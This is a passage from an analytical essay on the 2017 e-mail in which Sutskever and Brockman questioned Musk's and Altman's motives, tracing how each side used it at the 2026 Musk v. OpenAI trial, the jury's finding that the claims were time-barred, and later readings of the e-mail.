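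After the meeting with Musk, Brockman's tone changed. Musk had thought their fundraising target unrealistic but had encouraged them to try, and had offered to reduce his own title if that would attract a donor. Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers placed this passage directly after the sentence about honesty, as if Brockman were describing a plan. In the journal, the meeting comes between the two, and the later passage reads more like a decision not to convert the non-profit without Musk. OpenAI's own extract also omits text between them, marking the gap with an ellipsis.

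The decision may not have been very firm. Days later, according to the judge's order, Brockman wrote down what he called "our plan". He said that "making the billions" would be nice and that maybe they should "flip to a for profit". OpenAI left that entry out of its post.

Brockman and Sutskever therefore accepted the nonprofit as something to try, but still wanted a company. *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports Brockman's testimony that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The records mostly support him, if a commitment means a promise, though Musk could fairly have read more into "would like to continue" than was intended. The distinction also matters in law. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, who found it hard to see fraud without an explicit promise never to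 create a for-profit subsidiary.

OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk congratulated the others on their fundraising and agreed that they should seek $10 billion through an initial coin offering (the sale of a new cryptocurrency), which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. By the end of the month he had turned against the idea, writing that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman was still telling him that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

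Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 and agreed to keep donating and advising. According to OpenAI, he told the others that he supported their attempt to raise billions but did not think they could succeed, and that he would build AGI at Tesla instead.

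## How the litigants and outside readers have used the e-mail

The e-mail stayed private for seven years. Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court on 5 August. On 14 November his lawyers filed a longer complaint, the *First Amended Complaint* (2024), with 26 claims over 107 pages. Zilis and xAI, the AI company Musk started in 2023, joined him as plaintiffs. The e-mail became public that month, apparently as an exhibit to this complaint.

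Publishing the e-mail was a slightly odd choice for Musk's side, since Sutskever and Brockman had warned in it that Musk could become a dictator. *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (Blumberg and Burnson, 2024) reported that Musk was now accusing OpenAI of trying to corner the market for generative AI, but this does not explain the choice, because the e-mail does not support that accusation.

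Musk's side most likely used the thread because Altman endorsed the nonprofit at the end of it. Musk argued that he had supported a charity because its leaders assured him it would stay one, so he needed messages like Altman's. At the trial, his lawyers used Altman's message as evidence of such an assurance. Sutskever and Brockman's doubts about Altman's motives were also useful to them.

### OpenAI's version

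On 29 November Toberoff (2024), one of Musk's lawyers, asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain OpenAI until the trial. On 13 December OpenAI published its post of old messages, titled "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit". OpenAI openly argued its own side in the post, telling readers that Musk "should be competing in the marketplace rather than the courtroom".

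OpenAI reproduced the whole thread in the post and added its own narrative, which is all that many readers will have read. The narrative's quotations from the e-mail all come from the part addressed to Musk. They cover the wish to work with him, the path to "unilateral absolute control", and the fear that he would keep that control. Only the thread shows that Sutskever and Brockman had also doubted Altman and had let the prospect of money influence them.

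OpenAI also quoted the replies selectively. In the narrative, it included Musk's "Discussions are over" and his statement that the old terms were no longer on offer. It left out his instruction that Sutskever and Brockman continue as a nonprofit if they stayed, as well as Altman's enthusiastic answer. Those were the lines Musk's lawyers most wanted a jury to see.

OpenAI also introduced its quotation from Sutskever and Brockman with "As we told him." By then Sutskever had left the company, and Altman was running it. Altman had been one of the two recipients of the warning in 2017, but a reader of the narrative alone would probably have assumed that he helped give it. The heading "We rejected Elon's terms" is too strong. Sutskever and Brockman had asked for a meeting that day and hoped to save the deal, and Musk withdrew the terms.

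### Musk's testimony

When the trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt repeated the main argument of the December 2024 post. He told the jury that Musk had wanted "absolute control" of a for-profit OpenAI and that the other founders had refused to give it to one person.

Musk testified about the e-mail on 29 April. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026), he read aloud the line in which Sutskever and Brockman told him that absolute control was extremely important to him. He called the episode the "final straw", repeating a phrase from his 2017 reply. He said the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously", had not been entirely honest with him, and really wanted a for-profit in which they held "as much shareholder ownership as possible".

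The complaint about honesty has some support, because Sutskever and Brockman had admitted to not speaking their full truth. The complaint about a broken agreement is harder to assess. They had been close to a final commitment but had not made it, and Musk himself told the jury that the for-profit talks were just "brainstorming". Going back on an understanding reached in such talks is not much of a betrayal. As for shares, Sutskever and Brockman did not ask for more in the e-mail, and they offered to give theirs up. Musk's better evidence on that point was Brockman's journal.

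He also defended the terms. He was providing almost all the money, he said, so initial control made sense.

The next day Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, turned to Altman's one-line reply, exhibit 158. KTVU's *Live updates*, a local television station's log of the trial, records Musk saying that he kept funding OpenAI "as a result of these commitments to keep OpenAI a nonprofit". But OpenAI's lawyer had said that Musk's quarterly $5 million donations ended in May 2017, four months before Altman's reply. Musk seems to have paid mainly the office rent after that, so the reply cannot have led him to give most of his $38 million. It may still have kept him from attacking the project or leaving its board sooner.

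### Brockman and Sutskever

Molo questioned Brockman on 4 May about Musk's demand that they leave or continue with the nonprofit, and suggested that Brockman had indicated he would stay. He also asked about a deal worth $10 million that Altman had given Brockman. Birchall, the head of Musk's family office, had alerted Musk to the deal in August 2017, the month before the e-mail, and wrote, "Naturally, Greg is going to have greater allegiance toward Sam." Brockman denied concealing the deal but accepted that Musk had not known of it.

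If Musk believed this in September, he had reason to read the e-mail as a move against him by Altman's camp, but the text does not fit that reading very well. Sutskever and Brockman praised Altman for standing up to Musk, but they also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, and loyal allies would be unlikely to say that with his rival copied in.

Brockman was also asked about shares he held in Cerebras, the chip company that the e-mail discussed buying. He said he had never hidden them from Musk. If he already had them in September 2017, he had a personal interest in a purchase, though it probably didn't matter to him as a shareholder whether Tesla or OpenAI was the buyer.

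On 5 May Brockman testified that Musk had wanted total control and that this had worried him. "He knows rockets. He knows cars. He doesn't know AI," he said. He and Sutskever had made a different objection in the e-mail. They raised no doubts about Musk's competence, and their argument would have applied to an expert too.

Brockman then described a 2017 meeting that Musk had stormed out of after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he said, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). The meeting probably came before the e-mail, since Musk ruled out the for-profit within an hour of receiving it. If so, it helps explain why Sutskever and Brockman were afraid to raise the subject again. But Brockman's account also makes them sound firmer than the e-mail does, where they admitted they had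 been ready to ignore the question of long-term control. Perhaps they refused Musk outright control in the summer and then softened when he offered to let it shrink. Zilis's August memo, with its demand for an ironclad agreement, fits that sequence.

Sutskever testified on 11 May that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. This is much milder than the language of dictatorship he had used in 2017. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a reason to want the company to win, but he had also tried to remove Altman from it.

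OpenAI's lawyers had already shown the jury a text message from November 2015, before OpenAI launched, in which Sutskever worried that the work would become very stressful and that, with Musk "bankrolling" it, "it will be hard to stop". His concern about Musk's power over the project therefore predated the argument over shares, although in 2015 he seems to have been thinking about his own working life rather than who would control the world.

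### Altman's answer about the chief executive's title

Altman told the jury on 12 May that he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demand for control. He said the founders had not wanted AGI to be under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". The e-mail, which Altman did not write, makes a very similar argument.

Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days, but Altman added that Musk would not sign a contract to that effect, Bloomberg Government reported. If true, this would strengthen the argument considerably. It is consistent with Musk's board proposal of 13 September, which set no date for his control to end. But Altman was a defendant with a great deal to lose, and no document has surfaced in which Musk refuses such a contract.

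Altman also gave a fuller version of the story about Musk's children. The other founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. Musk said something like "I haven't thought about it a ton" and then suggested it might pass to his children, which Altman called "hair-raising". This version is weaker evidence that Musk planned to keep control than OpenAI's published recollection, because he was answering a question off the cuff and because an heir would have mattered even if he had died in the first year.

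On cross-examination, Molo asked Altman whether he had himself been fixated on becoming chief executive, and cited the passage in which Sutskever and Brockman said they did not understand why the title was so important to Altman. Altman explained, "I was thinking about running for governor at the time" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

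Altman's "political goals" were presumably a campaign for governor of California, which answers one of the e-mail's questions after more than eight years. It is much less clear why this would have made him want the CEO title. He could not have run an AI laboratory while governor, so the ambition might be a reason to doubt that he wanted the job for long. Or he might have thought that leading such a company would help a campaign. Sutskever and Brockman had asked how AGI connected to his politics, and he seems to have told the jury little more about that than he told the two men in 2017.

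Molo then asked Altman, who sits on the board that chooses OpenAI's chief executive, whether he would ever fire himself. "I have no current plans to do so," Altman replied, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Molo also played a 2024 podcast clip in which Altman conceded that the board had the legal power to dismiss him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". Molo was using against Altman the objection that Sutskever and Brockman had made to Musk, that a limit on one man's power does little if he can get around it. Savitt answered that the board had fired Altman, then rehired him and appointed a new board.

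### Closing arguments and the verdict

In his closing argument on 14 May, Molo said that Musk had accepted a for-profit subsidiary as long as it supported the nonprofit, and had wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially a philanthropic endeavor". Sarah Eddy, representing OpenAI, said that Musk had wanted a for-profit he could control and that the others "refused to turn the keys over to any one person, especially Elon Musk".

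The last three words are Eddy's addition to the e-mail's argument. They fit it poorly, because Sutskever and Brockman had written that their chance of success was greatest with Musk.

Neither side's account of 2017 could have decided the case by itself. Musk was suing for unjust enrichment and for breach of charitable trust, meaning that the defendants had misused assets given for a charitable purpose. Even if Musk had wanted control of OpenAI in 2017 and the founders were right to refuse him, they could still have broken their obligations later and wronged him as a donor. OpenAI's lawyers used the claim that he had sought control mainly to attack his credibility, arguing that he objected to a for-profit because it belonged to somebody else.

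On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The Ringer (2026) reported that his two claims had time limits of two and three years. Counted back from the federal complaint, these give cut-off dates in August 2022 and August 2021. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding, citing "a substantial amount of evidence", and dismissed the claims.

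The jurors made no finding about the e-mail. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that they answered only the questions about timing and never reached the allegations. The thread might have influenced them indirectly, because in September 2017 Musk already suspected that he was "a fool" paying for somebody else's start-up, and a juror could have taken that as a sign that he was on notice that early. But suspecting this in 2017 is very different from knowing what OpenAI did years later. Musk made this point on the stand when he said that thinking someone might steal your car is different from someone having stolen it.

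The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He is right that nobody ruled on the merits, but his prospects look poor. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that such rulings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances, because the time limit is usually a clear rule. Even in a successful appeal, the courts would have to address whether Musk sued in time before returning to what the founders had promised one another.

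### Readings outside the courtroom

Journalists who read the e-mail in 2024 disagreed about whom it mainly concerned. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* presented it as part of a power struggle over how to avoid an AI "dictatorship", and described Musk as frustrated at hearing that he would hold too much power. The Decoder, working from a compilation of the court e-mails on the forum LessWrong, wrote that "OpenAI's leadership" was worried about Musk. That phrase has the same fault as OpenAI's "we", because it includes Altman, who received the e-mail and did not send it.

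Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* led with the doubts about Altman and described the concerns about Musk as "similar". Its emphasis balances the one OpenAI chose a month later, but "similar" overstates how alike the two sets of concerns were. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk what they feared he would do with power, but they told Altman that they could not work out what he wanted, and in the same message credited him with restraining Musk.

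The e-mail could also be read as a sign that all four founders were improvising. Two of them admitted, six weeks into negotiating a company to build AGI, that they had not seriously considered what would happen if it worked. This reading has some merit, but it is unfair to the founders' longer record. Transformer quotes Altman writing to Musk in 2015 that he had been "thinking a lot" about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. The founders had feared from the start that one group might control AI, but they were slower to apply that fear to their own contract.

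### Did it foreshadow Altman's removal in 2023?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal. Readers who know this are likely to think of it when they read his 2017 questions to Altman, and Transformer's headline encourages the connection.

Sutskever's complaints about Altman in 2017 and 2023 were similar. In 2017 he complained that Altman's stated reasons for wanting a title kept changing. In 2023 he wrote a 52-page document for the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of setting executives against one another. He told the court that this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, so both times he tied Altman's character to the mission. He also waited both times. He and Brockman had kept quiet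 in 2017 out of fear, and The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote.

But that same testimony weakens the idea of one long distrust, because a year before the vote was about November 2022, five years after the e-mail. Sutskever stayed at OpenAI throughout, for much of that time under Altman, and he has not said that he spent those years doubting him. The complaints also differ in kind. People negotiating over a company often don't understand a colleague's motives, and saying so is much milder than calling him a liar. In 2017 Sutskever valued Altman as a check on someone else's power. Helen Toner, another director who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that by 2023 one of their concerns was Altman's resistance to board oversight.

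Brockman's conduct is another difficulty for treating the e-mail as a prediction of what happened in 2023. He signed the same questions as Sutskever but sided with Altman six years later, so the e-mail predicted, at most, how Sutskever would act.

The e-mail probably seems to foreshadow Altman's dismissal mostly because of hindsight. It became public a year afterward, when readers were already looking for early signs of the dismissal. If Sutskever had fallen out with Musk in 2023 instead, readers would have seen the longer and harsher passage about Musk as the early sign. The e-mail makes it somewhat more likely that Sutskever's unease about Altman dated back to 2017, but it is poor evidence that the unease lasted.

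The events of 2023 bear more directly on a different part of the e-mail, the argument that a threat to leave would have little force once the company was on track to AGI. After the board dismissed Altman, employees protested, Microsoft offered to hire him, Brockman and anyone who left with them, and Altman was back in five days. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter calling for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. The threat to leave was still powerful, at least at a company that had not yet built AGI, but the staff used it to restore a chief executive whom the board had tried to remove.
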